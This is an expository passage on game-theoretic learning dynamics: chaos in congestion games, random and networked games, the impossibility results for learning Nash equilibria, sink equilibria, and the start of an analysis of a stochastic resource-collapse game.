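Matching pennies keeps learners moving because one player's gain is the other's loss. Drivers choosing between two roads have no such conflict, since they all want to avoid the crowd and spreading out suits everyone. This is a congestion game and also a potential game, and replicator learners, who adjust in infinitely small steps, always reach its equilibrium. *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) showed that learning can become chaotic when the steps have a fixed size and traffic grows.

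### One line of arithmetic

Let N be the total traffic and x the share of it on the first road. The delay is αNx on the first road and βN(1 − x) on the second. The two delays are equal when x = β/(α + β), which we call b. At that split nobody gains by switching, so it is the Nash equilibrium. Since b does not depend on N, doubling the traffic doubles the delay on both roads but does not change the equilibrium split.

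Every driver learns by multiplicative weights. After each day, a driver multiplies each road's weight by (1 − ε) raised to the power of that road's delay, where ε is the learning rate. The model treats traffic as a continuum in which no single driver affects the delay, so a driver's probability of taking the first road is also the share of traffic on it. The next day's share is

x′ = x / (x + (1 − x) exp(a(x − b))), with a = (α + β) N ln(1/(1 − ε)).

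For small ε, a is roughly the learning rate times the traffic. Each day, the rule lowers the log-odds, ln(x/(1 − x)), by a(x − b).

Suppose the share is a small amount d above b. The log-odds are then too high by about d/(b(1 − b)), and the update subtracts ad. Dividing what remains by the original error gives

slope at equilibrium = 1 − a·b(1 − b).

With a slope between 0 and −1, drivers overcorrect but end up closer to equilibrium than before, while with a slope below −1 they end up further away. Learning therefore settles only while a is below 2/(b(1 − b)), and then it does so from every mixed starting point. The limit is 8 for an even split, about 9.5 for b = 0.7 and about 22 for b = 0.9.

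Here is the share of traffic on the first road for b = 0.7, with a below the limit (a = 8) and above it (a = 16). At a learning rate of 1 percent, with α + β = 1, these values correspond to about 800 and 1,600 units of traffic.

| Day | a = 8 | a = 16 | a = 16, slightly different start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.1% |
| 1 | 83.2% | 96.1% | 96.0% |
| 2 | 63.3% | 27.4% | 27.3% |
| 3 | 74.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
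| 4 | 67.0% | 74.8% | 74.9% |
| 5 | 72.1% | 58.0% | 57.6% |
| 10 | 69.7% | 53.5% | 51.6% |
| 15 | 70.0% | 47.7% | 51.8% |
| 20 | 70.0% | 71.9% | 51.0% |

At a = 8, the drivers overshoot by less each day. At a = 16, nearly all of them take the first road one day, and most leave it the next because it was slow. The two runs at a = 16 start 0.1 percentage points apart and differ by 21 points on day 20.

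From day 9 the last run comes close to a five-day cycle, with shares near 77, 52, 95, 26 and almost 100 percent. The cycle is unstable, and the run's distance from it roughly triples every five days. For a map of this kind, the existence of any cycle whose length is not a power of two, even an unstable one, is enough to prove chaos.

Above the limit, the behaviour depends on b. If the equilibrium is an even split, almost every starting point leads to a two-day cycle, however large a becomes. For any other b, Chotibut and colleagues prove that a large enough a produces a three-day cycle, along with cycles of every other length and chaos. As a rises towards that level, learning typically passes through cycles of two days, then four, then eight.

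The paper uses Li and Yorke's definition of chaos, which requires an uncountable set of starting points whose paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and separate again. This set can be so small that a randomly chosen starting point would almost never belong to it. The paper's numerical maps show bands of chaos separated by bands where drivers settle into short, stable cycles. So the theorem rules out a simple description of all paths, but an observer at a particular traffic level may still see a regular cycle. At b = 0.61, some traffic levels have two stable cycles, and the first day's split determines which one the drivers end up in.

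### The average is right and the delay is worse

Over the first 20 days of the a = 16 run, the average share on the first road is 69.7 percent, almost exactly the equilibrium. As in matching pennies, this follows from the log-odds, whose total change over many days is −a times the sum of (x − b). Chotibut and colleagues show that the log-odds stay within fixed limits, so the sum does too, and the sum divided by the number of days approaches zero as the days increase. The average share therefore approaches b at every traffic level, including the chaotic ones.

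Delay is another matter, because it depends on how far the share strays:

average total delay ÷ lowest possible total delay = 1 + variance/(b(1 − b)),

where the variance is the average squared distance of x from b. In the same 20 days this comes to 1.35, so drivers lose 35 percent more time than they would at equilibrium. More of them are on a road on the days when it is slow. A driver who ignored all experience and took the first road every day would have had almost exactly the equilibrium delay, so the extra 35 percent is also the learners' regret.

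The price of anarchy is the total travel time at the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest total travel time a central planner could achieve. In networks with linear delays, it is at most 4/3 for a continuum of drivers and 5/2 for discrete drivers. In the two-road game it is exactly 1, so selfish drivers at equilibrium do as well as a planner could. Tim Roughgarden extended such bounds to learners who never reach equilibrium, if their average regret is small.

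The low-regret condition fails here. With a fixed learning rate, regret jumps above zero as soon as traffic passes the limit, and it stays above zero. The even split is the worst case. At a = 16, the share of drivers on the first road alternates between 2 and 98 percent, and total delay is 1.92 times the optimum. As traffic grows, this ratio approaches 2, the highest that any split can produce, even though the game's price of anarchy is 1. The theorem about low-regret learners remains true, but an analyst who applies it to a busy network has to show that regret is low within the period of interest.

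### Whether smaller steps help

Unlike in matching pennies, a small enough fixed learning rate removes the instability here, because stability depends on the learning rate multiplied by the amount of traffic. A cap on learning rates, one of the safeguards that Hammond and colleagues propose, would therefore work, but a cap that is safe at one traffic level can fail at twice that level.

Many algorithms shrink their learning rate over time, often as 1/√n on day n. With constant traffic, a eventually falls below the limit. For b = 0.7 and α + β = 1, that takes about (N/9.5)² days, which is about 30 years with 1,000 units of traffic and about 3,000 years with 10,000. Programs that update once a second would need only 13 days in the second case, so shrinking rates are a much stronger objection to predictions of lasting chaos for software than for commuters. If traffic instead grows in proportion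 to √n, it cancels the shrinking steps, and learning can stay chaotic forever.

A rule might instead adjust its learning rate based on past costs. In *Chaos persists in large-scale multi-agent learning despite adaptive learning rates*, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues (2023) prove that chaos still occurs with such rules in congestion games with large populations, even with only two strategies. They note that adaptive rates improve convergence in small games.

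A simpler remedy is to divide every delay by the largest possible delay before learning from it. Theorists do this routinely, and it stops a from growing with N. Chotibut and colleagues call it a trick that hides the problem, because regret that looks small is then measured in units of the worst traffic jam a city could have. The rescaling is misleading in an analysis of drivers who react to actual minutes. It does stabilise the map when built into a program, but the program then learns slowly. At a = 0.02 and b = 0.7, each day removes only about 0.4 percent of the distance to equilibrium.

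### Drivers who differ

So far every driver has had the same learning rate and the same initial habits. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, published in 2025, lets both vary, with any number of types. Each type has its own a and its own share on the first road, but all types react to the same imbalance, the difference between the total share on the first road and b. A single running total of that imbalance therefore determines every type's share on the first road, so the analysis still needs only one dimension.

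The game now has infinitely many equilibria, because the total share must equal b but who takes which road can vary. The starting habits determine which arrangement results. The paper proves that learning settles if every type's a is below 8, whatever b is. If b is not one half and every type's a is large enough, learning is chaotic. Even then, the average total share converges to b and the average delays on the two roads become equal, although the average share of an individual type generally differs from its equilibrium value.

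These theorems don't cover populations that mix fast and slow learners. The one-dimensional form partly covers them, since the slope at a resting point is 1 minus the population average of a·x(1 − x). A type that nearly always takes the same road adds little to that average, however fast it learns, so habit has a stabilising effect. Suppose b = 0.7, and half the drivers settle on taking the first road 95 percent of the time while the other half settle on 45 percent. The resting point is then stable up to a = 13.6, compared with 9.5 for identical drivers.

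Diversity among learners raises the stability limit in some cases but doesn't remove it. One of the paper's examples has two equal groups, one learning three times as fast as the other, with b = 0.3. By the same formula, their resting point stays stable until the two values of a reach about 4.6 and 13.7, so the faster group's value can be well above 8. At higher rates, the simulations show cycles and chaos. A second example, with 999 types whose values of a range from 6 to 42, is also chaotic, though its average delays still even out within a few dozen rounds.

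### Drivers who forget, and drivers who fear an accident

Forgetting helped learners reach equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors. In the road game its effect is mixed. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2022), in *Unpredictable Dynamics in Congestion Games*, let past delays fade, so that each day the drivers' log-odds first shrink by a fraction σ. The resting point x̄ moves from b towards an even split, and the slope there becomes

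1 − σ − a·x̄(1 − x̄).

The extra −σ brings the slope closer to −1, so forgetful drivers' route choices become unstable at lower traffic. For b = 0.4, the limit on a falls from 8.3 with perfect memory to about 6.1 at σ = 0.5. Memory is stabilising here because drivers who carry over less of yesterday's habit shift their route choices more after the same bad day.

Well above the limit, forgetting can prevent chaos. When b lies between (1 − σ)/(2 − σ) and 1/(2 − σ), a large enough a leads almost every starting point to a two-day cycle. Outside that range, a large enough a leads to chaos. For b = 0.4 and a = 35, drivers with perfect memory behave chaotically, while those with σ = 0.5 alternate between two splits. For b = 0.7, drivers would have to discard more than 57 percent of the past each day to avoid chaos at large a. A two-day cycle is easy to forecast, and a planner could counteract it,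 but the drivers still swing from one crowded road to the other.

*Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (Metaxas and Sapsis, 2026) adds a rare disaster, such as a major accident, that can strike only the first road. The risk rises with that road's traffic. Drivers share a belief about the risk, update it gradually, and count the loss they fear as part of the delay. The state now has two dimensions, the share and the belief.

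In the original map, a stable equilibrium attracts every mixed starting point, but this no longer holds once the second dimension is added. In one setting, with b = 0.3 and a = 14, the equilibrium and a three-day cycle are both stable. At a = 15.5, the equilibrium coexists with two chaotic attractors, and the boundaries between the basins are fractal, so a tiny change in the initial share or belief can determine whether traffic ever settles. An analyst can therefore no longer tell where learning ends by checking the slope at equilibrium.

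Very fast learning is predictable again in this model. At the highest values of a that Metaxas and Sapsis examined, the only attractor left is a five-day cycle, or a seven-day cycle with different risk parameters. Most of these results come from numerical work at chosen parameter values, but they prove that the averages still converge to the equilibrium. They warn that these averages can conceal complicated behaviour.

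### How far two roads can stand for a real system

The instability also occurs with more than two roads and with nonlinear delays. Chotibut and colleagues prove that learning becomes chaotic at high traffic for any number of parallel roads, except for two identical roads, which produce a two-day cycle. They also prove this for two unequal roads whose delays grow as a power of the traffic. In that case, the average delays on the two roads become equal, but the average share of traffic on each road need not match the equilibrium.

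The analysis is harder with a finite number of drivers than with a continuum. Their proof for N separate drivers assumes that all of them start with the same probabilities, a start they say they chose to get the negative result. The proof shows that chaos can occur among finitely many learners, but not how often it occurs from ordinary starting points. They also cite simulations by Appavoo and colleagues in which 20 mobile devices chose among three wireless networks. Multiplicative weights and a related algorithm that uses only the results of its own choices failed to settle, and both did worse than simple greedy selection. The simulations are useful evidence about small groups, but slow learning could explain the results as well as chaos could, and Appavoo and colleagues attribute them to the algorithm's slow rate of stabilisation.

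The model assumes that all drivers see the delay on both roads and update on the same day. This timing matters more than the road layout. If only a random half of the drivers revised their habits each day, the correction near equilibrium would be half as large and the limit on a would double. Commuters who change routes at different times should therefore be steadier than the equation predicts. Navigation software that sends the same delay figures to all its users at once is much closer to the model, as would be programs that choose among shared servers on a common schedule.

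The size of a in practice is also uncertain. Bielawski and colleagues cite laboratory estimates of how sharply people respond to payoffs, which sometimes reach double digits, and estimates of forgetting, which are reliably positive but vary widely between games. These estimates make the unstable range plausible for people, but they don't show whether any particular road or network falls in it, because a also depends on the traffic and on the scale on which drivers perceive delay. To apply the limit to a real system, an engineer would have to measure how much of the traffic switches routes after one bad day.

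## Games in general, and whether learning must reach equilibrium

Researchers chose matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and the two-road game because they could analyse them, so these games don't show how often learning fails to settle. A fairer test is to draw the payoffs of many games at random, let agents learn in each one, and count the outcomes.

### Random games for two players

In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011), Galla and Farmer did this for two players with 50 actions each. They drew every payoff from a normal distribution with mean zero and kept them all fixed while the players learned. A number Γ sets the correlation between the two players' payoffs from the same outcome. At Γ = −1 one player's gain is the other's loss, at Γ = 0 the payoffs are unrelated, and at Γ = 1 they are identical.

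Like Sato and Crutchfield's agents, the players keep a running score for each action, which loses a fraction α of its value each round, and they choose actions with probability proportional to exp(β · score). If an action keeps earning u, its score settles at u/α, so its probability is proportional to exp(βu/α). The ratio α/β is therefore the softmax temperature, and a longer memory (smaller α) means a lower temperature. When α and β are both small, only this ratio matters.

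The outcome depends mainly on Γ and the temperature.

| | Low temperature (long memory) | High temperature (short memory) |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed payoffs (Γ < 0) | Mostly chaos | One resting point |
| Unrelated payoffs (Γ near 0) | Cycles and chaos | One resting point |
| Shared interests (Γ > 0) | Many resting points | One resting point |

Exactly zero-sum games are an exception, because in them two players settle at any temperature above zero. The boundaries are blurred with 50 actions, and two games drawn with the same settings can behave differently. Some runs look chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settle.

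In the most extreme runs, an action's probability could fall as low as 10⁻⁷² and later rise until the player used it often. Payoffs went through calm periods broken by bursts of large changes, as prices do in financial markets. Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games are unlearnable by any method that works from past data. When play follows a cycle, or chaos with few dimensions, an agent can forecast it by finding a similar moment in the past and seeing what came next. In chaos with many dimensions, similar moments almost never recur. This is a good argument against forecasting from similar moments, but Galla and Farmer ran only one family of learning rules, so their conjecture about all methods is untested.

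### What more players do

Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the method to p players. When payoffs are unrelated and there are very many actions, they found that learning settles only if the temperature is above an exact boundary, √(e(p − 1)), where e is about 2.718. Temperature is measured in units of the typical spread of one player's payoffs across actions when everyone else plays at random.

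The boundary comes from a feedback loop. If my opponents concentrate on a few actions, my payoffs average over fewer cases, so they differ more from action to action. I then concentrate more too, which makes my opponents' payoffs differ more. A high temperature weakens this loop, so concentration levels off. Below the boundary, no level of concentration in my opponents would lead me to concentrate to the same degree. Extra opponents strengthen the loop because the effects of their concentration multiply.

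The same equations give the share of actions that players effectively use at the boundary. A player who plays half the actions equally often and never plays the rest has a share of 50 percent.

| Players | Lowest temperature at which learning settles | Share of actions in effective use there |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.65 | 37% |
| 3 | 2.33 | 61% |
| 5 | 3.30 | 78% |
| 10 | 4.95 | 89% |
| 101 | 16.5 | 99% |

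With a hundred opponents, agents can settle only by choosing almost at random, which can be far from any Nash equilibrium.

Having more players also removes the protection that zero-sum payoffs give in two-player games. With three or more players, Sanders and colleagues found chaos across a whole range of low temperatures, even when all payoffs summed to zero. They simulated only two to five players, with 50 actions each for two players and 4 each for five, because larger games need too many payoffs. Ten players with ten actions each would need a hundred billion. The theory matched the two-player simulations well but somewhat overestimated the size of the unstable region for five players.

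When there are many players, learning may never settle, even if each player has only two actions. *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game* (Chan and Galla, 2026) studies a large group in which everyone plays a separate two-action game with everyone else but must use the same action in all of them. The group settles at a single possible resting point, settles at one of many, or never settles, depending on the players' memory and how opposed their payoffs are.

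### Connections matter more than numbers

In most real systems, an agent interacts with only some of the others. Hussain and Belardinelli (2024), in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks*, placed softmax Q-learners on a network where each agent plays a two-player game with each neighbour and adds up the payoffs. Their stability condition depends on the number of neighbours but not on the total number of agents.

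One study compared a ring, where each agent has two neighbours, with a network that connects every agent to every other. In one test, 50 agents played a version of rock-paper-scissors. A temperature of about 0.3 was enough for play on the ring to settle, while the full network needed a much higher one. In randomly drawn games, adding agents to the ring did not change the temperature needed for play to settle. Runs stopped after 75,000 steps, so some that were counted as unsettled may have settled later.

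In their equations, extra neighbours destabilise learning only because agents add up their payoffs from more games, which makes the totals larger. If agents learned from their average payoff per neighbour, extra neighbours would make learning steadier. The units in which agents measure their payoffs can therefore determine whether they settle, as with the rescaled delays in the road game.

Their analysis assumes that every agent has the same number of neighbours. *Convergence and Connectivity* (2025) drops this assumption and reports the same pattern on randomly drawn networks, where denser connections require more exploration. For individual games, rather than averages over random ones, *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (2024) proves that enough exploration makes Q-learning settle in any network game, and that for some networks the amount required does not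 grow with the number of agents.

### Are real games like random ones?

We can infer little about auctions from an average over Galla and Farmer's random games, because an auction is a very improbable draw from their distribution. Their defence of the method, that any particular game is a possible draw, is therefore weak.

Size is one difference between the games people study and the games in these experiments. Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, sort two-player, two-action games by which action each player prefers against each action of the other. Best replies form a cycle in only two of the sixteen possible patterns, both like matching pennies. If payoffs are drawn independently at random, one game in eight has such a cycle. *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (2017) finds that cycles become dominant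 as players get more actions and their payoffs become more opposed. Cycles also predict when six learning rules fail to settle.

Real games can have a structure that games with random payoffs lack. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) examined nine two-player zero-sum games and found that strategies differ in overall strength, and that those of similar strength form rock-paper-scissors cycles. A learner in such a game can improve for a long time, even though it would cycle among strategies of equal strength.

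The most direct test, from economics, is *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025). It splits any game's incentives into a potential part, which pulls learners towards equilibrium, and a harmonic part, which makes them cycle, as in matching pennies. Potentialness measures how large the potential part is. Learning rarely converged in random games scoring below 0.4 and mostly converged in those scoring above 0.6. Adding players or actions lowers the typical score. First-price and second-price auctions score much higher than all-pay auctions, in which losers also pay their bids. Learning converged in the first two but not in the all-pay auction with known valuations. Random games are therefore a reasonable default when nothing is known about a game's structure, but measuring the actual game is better.

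Whether agents reach equilibrium also depends on the order in which they move. In *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*, Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2021) studied players who switch to their best reply one at a time. In large games, players moving in a fixed rotation almost never reached a pure equilibrium (one without randomising), but when a randomly chosen player moved each time, they almost always reached one if it existed.

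*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2023) explains why randomness helps players reach equilibrium. When there are many players with few actions each, nearly every game that has a pure equilibrium also has a path of best replies to it from every other outcome. Players who randomly either switch to a best reply or keep their current action will eventually follow such a path. This is consistent with the chaos results, in which all agents update together by a fixed formula. The finding doesn't cover games without a pure equilibrium, which make up about 37 percent of large random games with independent payoffs. The paper also leaves open how long the search takes, and a game with 50 players and two actions each has about a million billion outcomes.

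### A proof that no rule of a certain kind always works

Each of these failures is specific to a particular learning rule, but Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved a limit that applies to a large class of rules. No uncoupled dynamics, in which each player adjusts without knowing the others' payoffs, converge to Nash equilibrium in every game. In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) asked whether rules without that restriction could converge in every game.

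They first needed a definition of where a process ends up that also covers cycles and chaos, so they used chain recurrence. A joint strategy is chain recurrent if play that starts there can return by following the learning rule for a while, making a tiny jump, following the rule again, and so on, however small the jumps have to be. Under the replicator equation, every point in matching pennies is chain recurrent, because play circles back even without jumps. In the prisoner's dilemma, only the four corners are, because everywhere else play moves steadily towards defection and tiny jumps can't undo that. The mathematician Charles Conley proved that every path approaches the chain recurrent set. Outside this set, some quantity always falls along the path, as height does for a ball rolling downhill.

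A rule that fits equilibrium theory perfectly would have a chain recurrent set consisting of exactly the Nash equilibria. Milionis and colleagues found that no such rule exists for a game first published by Kohlberg and Mertens. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Middle | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

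Top–Left is an equilibrium. The column player also earns 1 from Right, so Top–Right is an equilibrium too, as is every mixture between them. From Top–Right, the row player can switch to Middle without loss, which gives Middle–Right. Similar switches lead through Middle–Centre, Bottom–Centre and Bottom–Left back to Top–Left. The Nash equilibria are exactly the points on this six-sided ring.

The set of all joint strategies is a solid four-dimensional block with no holes. If every path led to the ring and stayed near it, the learning rule would eventually squeeze the whole block into a thin tube around the ring. That would require tearing the block, which a continuous motion can't do, just as nobody can pull a rubber disc onto its rim without making a hole in it. Some paths must therefore stay away from the ring. The formal proof uses the Conley index, which records the holes in a set. If every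 path reached the ring, the index of the ring would have to match that of the block, but the ring has a hole and the block has none.

### What the theorem leaves open

The obvious objection is that games with a ring of equilibria are exceptional, since almost any small change to the payoffs breaks the ring into separate points. For games without such coincidences in the payoffs, Milionis and colleagues themselves describe a rule that reaches equilibrium. It picks one equilibrium and moves straight towards it, slowing down as the players' possible gains from deviating shrink. It is hard to call this learning, because someone has to find the equilibrium before play starts.

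Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that the theorem also sets a very high standard. A rule that heads straight for one chosen equilibrium brings every path to an equilibrium, even in the ring game, but it fails the theorem's test because tiny jumps could carry play around the ring, off it, and back across the middle. Any memoryless rule for this game either abandons some of the equilibria or allows such loops. This conclusion is weaker than the common summary that some starting points can never reach equilibrium.

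A similar result holds for approximate equilibria, or ε-equilibria, in which no player can gain more than ε by switching strategies. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the set of ε-equilibria in the ring game still has a hole through it for ε up to about 0.09, so the same argument applies. Small changes to the payoffs don't close the hole, and the theorem therefore covers a range of ordinary games. However, it again requires the chain recurrent set to equal the entire set of ε-equilibria, so it does not prove that every rule stays more than 0.09 away from equilibrium.

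The theorem covers rules in which the next joint strategy depends continuously on the current one alone, such as the replicator equation and multiplicative weights with a fixed step size. It does not cover rules that use randomness, or rules that depend on earlier rounds, such as the optimistic learning rules that converge in matching pennies.

### Finding equilibrium by luck

Foster and Young designed a rule that relies on random search. Each player draws a mixed strategy at random, plays it for a trial period, and then checks their regret. If the regret is high, the player draws again; otherwise, they keep the strategy. Eventually, all the players draw strategies that are close to an equilibrium. They then have little regret, so they all keep their strategies. The players don't need to know one another's payoffs.

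The rule can take a very long time to reach equilibrium. Suppose each player has two actions and must draw a probability within a window one tenth wide. If everyone draws at once, ten players will all succeed on average once in ten billion attempts. With trial periods of 100 rounds and a million rounds per second, that takes about 12 days. Twenty players need about 300 million years. *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (2013) confirms that a later version of the rule converges exponentially more slowly as the number of players and actions grows. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) describes several other guess-and-check rules with the same exponential slowdown.

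Low-regret learners reach a weaker goal much sooner. Their record of joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no agent would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. Bichler and colleagues warn that this standard is loose, because in some games it allows every player to use only actions that are worse than some alternative whatever the others do.

### Whether the obstacle is computation

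Because learning rules that converge exist for nearly every game, Biggar and colleagues argue that the barrier is how hard it is to compute a single step. Finding a Nash equilibrium is among the hardest problems in a class called PPAD, and computer scientists generally believe no efficient algorithm solves every problem in that class. This doesn't immediately rule out learning an equilibrium, since each step could be easy to compute even if the rule needs exponentially many.

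Biggar and colleagues show that even one step of the straight-line rule is too hard to compute efficiently. The chosen equilibrium must lie on the line in the direction of motion, and they give an efficient method for finding equilibria on a given line. An agent that could efficiently compute the direction of motion at even one point could therefore efficiently find the equilibrium. They prove a similar result for a second, more elaborate family of convergent rules.

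They conjecture that if a rule with efficiently computable steps always reached equilibrium, every problem in PPAD would be easy to solve. They have not proved this, and they show that the usual kind of proof, which treats the learning rule as a black box and only queries its outputs, probably won't work. An efficient rule that reaches equilibrium in every game may therefore exist, though nobody has found one in seventy years of searching.

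### Sink equilibria

If learning often ends somewhere other than a Nash equilibrium, an analyst needs another way to describe where it ends. The leading proposal starts from a preference graph. Each pure outcome of the game is a dot, and an arrow leads from one outcome to another if a single player can make that change without lowering its own payoff. A sink equilibrium is a group of outcomes that no arrow leaves and in which following arrows leads from any outcome to any other. A strict Nash equilibrium is a sink equilibrium with one member.

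In the number game based on Shapley's example, the first player wants to match the second player's number, and the second wants to be one ahead of the first. In a variant, both lose 0.1 whenever neither succeeds, so no player is ever indifferent between two outcomes.

| | Second picks 1 | Second picks 2 | Second picks 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First picks 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | −0.1, −0.1 |
| First picks 2 | −0.1, −0.1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
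| First picks 3 | 0, 1 | −0.1, −0.1 | 1, 0 |

At 1–1 only the second player can gain, and only by moving to 2. At 1–2 only the first can gain, again by moving to 2. Following the arrows gives the loop

1–1 → 1–2 → 2–2 → 2–3 → 3–3 → 3–1 → 1–1.

Each of the other three outcomes has four arrows, all leading into the loop, and no arrow leads out of it. The six outcomes in the loop are therefore the game's only sink equilibrium. The game's only Nash equilibrium, where both players choose at random, doesn't appear in the graph.

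*Swim till You Sink* (Hakim, Milionis and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for finding sink equilibria in time almost proportional to the size of the payoff table. The paper also estimates how likely play is to end in each sink by letting it follow arrows at random, with probabilities proportional to the gains. If one hunter in the stag hunt goes for the stag and the other for the hare, the stag hunter would gain 2 by switching and the hare hunter would gain 1, so play ends with both hunting hare two times out of three. These probabilities describe a random walk between pure outcomes, so they need not match the sizes of the basins of the replicator equation.

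### Which cycles last

Biggar and Papadimitriou give an efficient test of whether a proposed cycle in the graph attracts learners. They track the running total of what each action would have earned. While the players repeat one outcome, the totals change at a constant rate until some player's best action changes. A small matrix describes each such stretch, and multiplying the matrices gives the effect of one full lap. If the cycle is stable, the product's largest eigenvalue is above 1, and each lap is longer than the last by that factor. For the number game above, the factor is about 15, since each outcome lasts about 57 percent longer than the one before. In matching pennies it is exactly 1, so laps stay the same length and no single cycle attracts the others.

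The test applies to players who always choose the best reply to past play. Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that the same cycles are stable under the replicator equation, because the two kinds of learner behave almost identically once the running totals are large. They also prove that a sink equilibrium consisting of a single cycle attracts replicator learners whatever the size of the payoffs. We can therefore predict cycling in the number game from the arrows alone.

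More complicated sinks are less reliable. Papadimitriou and Piliouras conjectured that sink equilibria correspond exactly to the smallest attractors of the replicator equation, but *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (2025) disproved this. *What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) gives an example with three players and two actions each. No arrow leaves a certain group of outcomes, yet learners can start arbitrarily close to it and still drift away. The arrows show which deviations raise a player's payoff but not by how much, and the size of the gain matters when several players are mixing at once.

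Abbadi and colleagues prove that the graph still limits which attractors are possible. For a broad family of low-regret rules in continuous time, the pure outcomes in any attractor must form a group that no arrow leaves. If arrows connect every outcome to every other, no smaller region can attract all the play near it. When the group consists of all combinations of some actions for each player, having no outgoing arrows is also enough to guarantee an attractor. For other groups, they give an additional test that uses the payoffs.

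### Games in which learning does settle

Convergence theorems exist for several classes of game, though each applies only to certain learning rules.

| Class of game | What defines it | What learners do |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance-solvable | Repeatedly deleting actions that are always worse leaves one outcome | Replicator learners and many others reach that outcome |
| Potential, including congestion games | One quantity rises whenever any agent improves its own payoff | Low-regret learners reach equilibrium if their steps are small enough |
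| Supermodular | Each agent wants to do more when the others do more | Adaptive learners abandon every action that repeated deletion would remove |
| Weakly acyclic | Some path of best replies leads from every outcome to a pure equilibrium | Agents that reply at random times eventually reach one |
| Two players, one with only two actions | No condition on the payoffs beyond excluding ties | Average play under fictitious play approaches equilibrium |
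| Two-player zero-sum | One agent's gain is the other's loss | Averages approach equilibrium for low-regret rules, and softmax Q-learners settle near it at low temperatures |
| Any network game | Agents play two-player games with their neighbours | Softmax Q-learners settle if they explore enough, usually away from Nash equilibrium |

Outside these classes, a strict Nash equilibrium still attracts low-regret learners that start close enough to it. In supermodular games, the theorem identifies a single outcome only if repeated deletion of dominated strategies leaves just one.

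Learning behaves best in games with no cycles of best replies, a class that includes all potential games. Johnston and colleagues prove that, among random games with a pure equilibrium, the share in this class shrinks to zero as players are added. Weakly acyclic games are common when there are many players and few actions, but convergence in them depends on random timing and may take very long.

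## A shared resource that can collapse, where small changes tip learners between cooperation and defection

The games so far had fixed payoffs, but agents that share a fishery or a server change the resource they depend on. Game theorists model this as a stochastic game, in which the environment moves between states, each with its own payoffs. Barfuss and colleagues analyse one with two agents and two states, which is small enough that a reader can check much of the analysis by hand.

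### The collapse game

The resource is either prosperous or degraded. In a prosperous round, each agent can cooperate by paying 5 into a common pot, or defect by paying nothing. The pot grows by a fifth and the agents split it equally, which gives these payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1 | −2 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 0 |

Each defector adds 10 percentage points to the chance that the resource collapses in that round. If a round begins or ends with the resource degraded, both agents get −5 instead of the payoff in the table. A degraded resource has a 1 percent chance per round of recovering, whatever the agents do.

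If both always defect, a prosperous spell lasts five rounds on average and a degraded one lasts 100, so each agent averages about −4.8 per round. If both always cooperate, a prosperous resource never collapses and each earns 1 per round. But an agent that cares only about the current round should defect, because even allowing for the risk of an immediate −5, defecting earns it 1.2 more if the other cooperates and 1.3 more if the other defects.

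### The update equation

The agents are actor-critic learners, which store their action probabilities directly and adjust them using estimates of how valuable each state is. The averaged equation for the probability of taking action a in state s is

new probability = old probability × exp(η · δ) / Z.

Here η is the learning rate and δ is the temporal-difference error, averaged over the other agent's possible actions and over whether the resource collapses. For a single round, this error is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the agent's current estimate. Z is the sum of the numerators for both actions, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

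This is multiplicative weights with long-run value in place of the payoff from one round. The agent's current estimate is the same for both actions, so it cancels when we divide by Z. We calculate the value of each state by assuming that both agents keep their present strategies. The value of a state is then its average reward plus the discounted average value of the next state, which gives two linear equations in two unknowns. We solve them again after every update because the strategies have changed.

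Suppose the discount factor is 0.75 and both agents cooperate half the time while the resource is prosperous. Defecting earns an agent 1.25 more this round but makes a collapse 10 percentage points more likely. Starting the next round with a prosperous resource is worth 15.0 more than starting with a degraded one, so the expected future loss from defecting is 0.1 × 0.75 × 15.0, or about 1.12. The immediate gain exceeds this loss by about 0.13, so at a learning rate of 0.1, one update lowers each agent's probability of cooperating from 50 to 49.7 percent.

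If both cooperate 70 percent of the time instead, the immediate gain from defecting is 1.23 and the future loss is 1.33, so cooperation rises. A prosperous resource is worth more to an agent when the other agent is likely to preserve it, so both cooperation and defection reinforce themselves.

### Two end states and a long pause between them

Choices in the degraded state have no effect, so the joint strategy is again a point in a square, with one axis for each agent's probability of cooperating while the resource is prosperous. At a discount factor of 0.75, learning ends in one of two corners, full cooperation or full defection. The boundary between the starting strategies that lead to each corner passes through a saddle, a rest point that learning approaches from some directions and moves away from in others. At the saddle, each agent cooperates about 61 percent of the time in the prosperous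 state.

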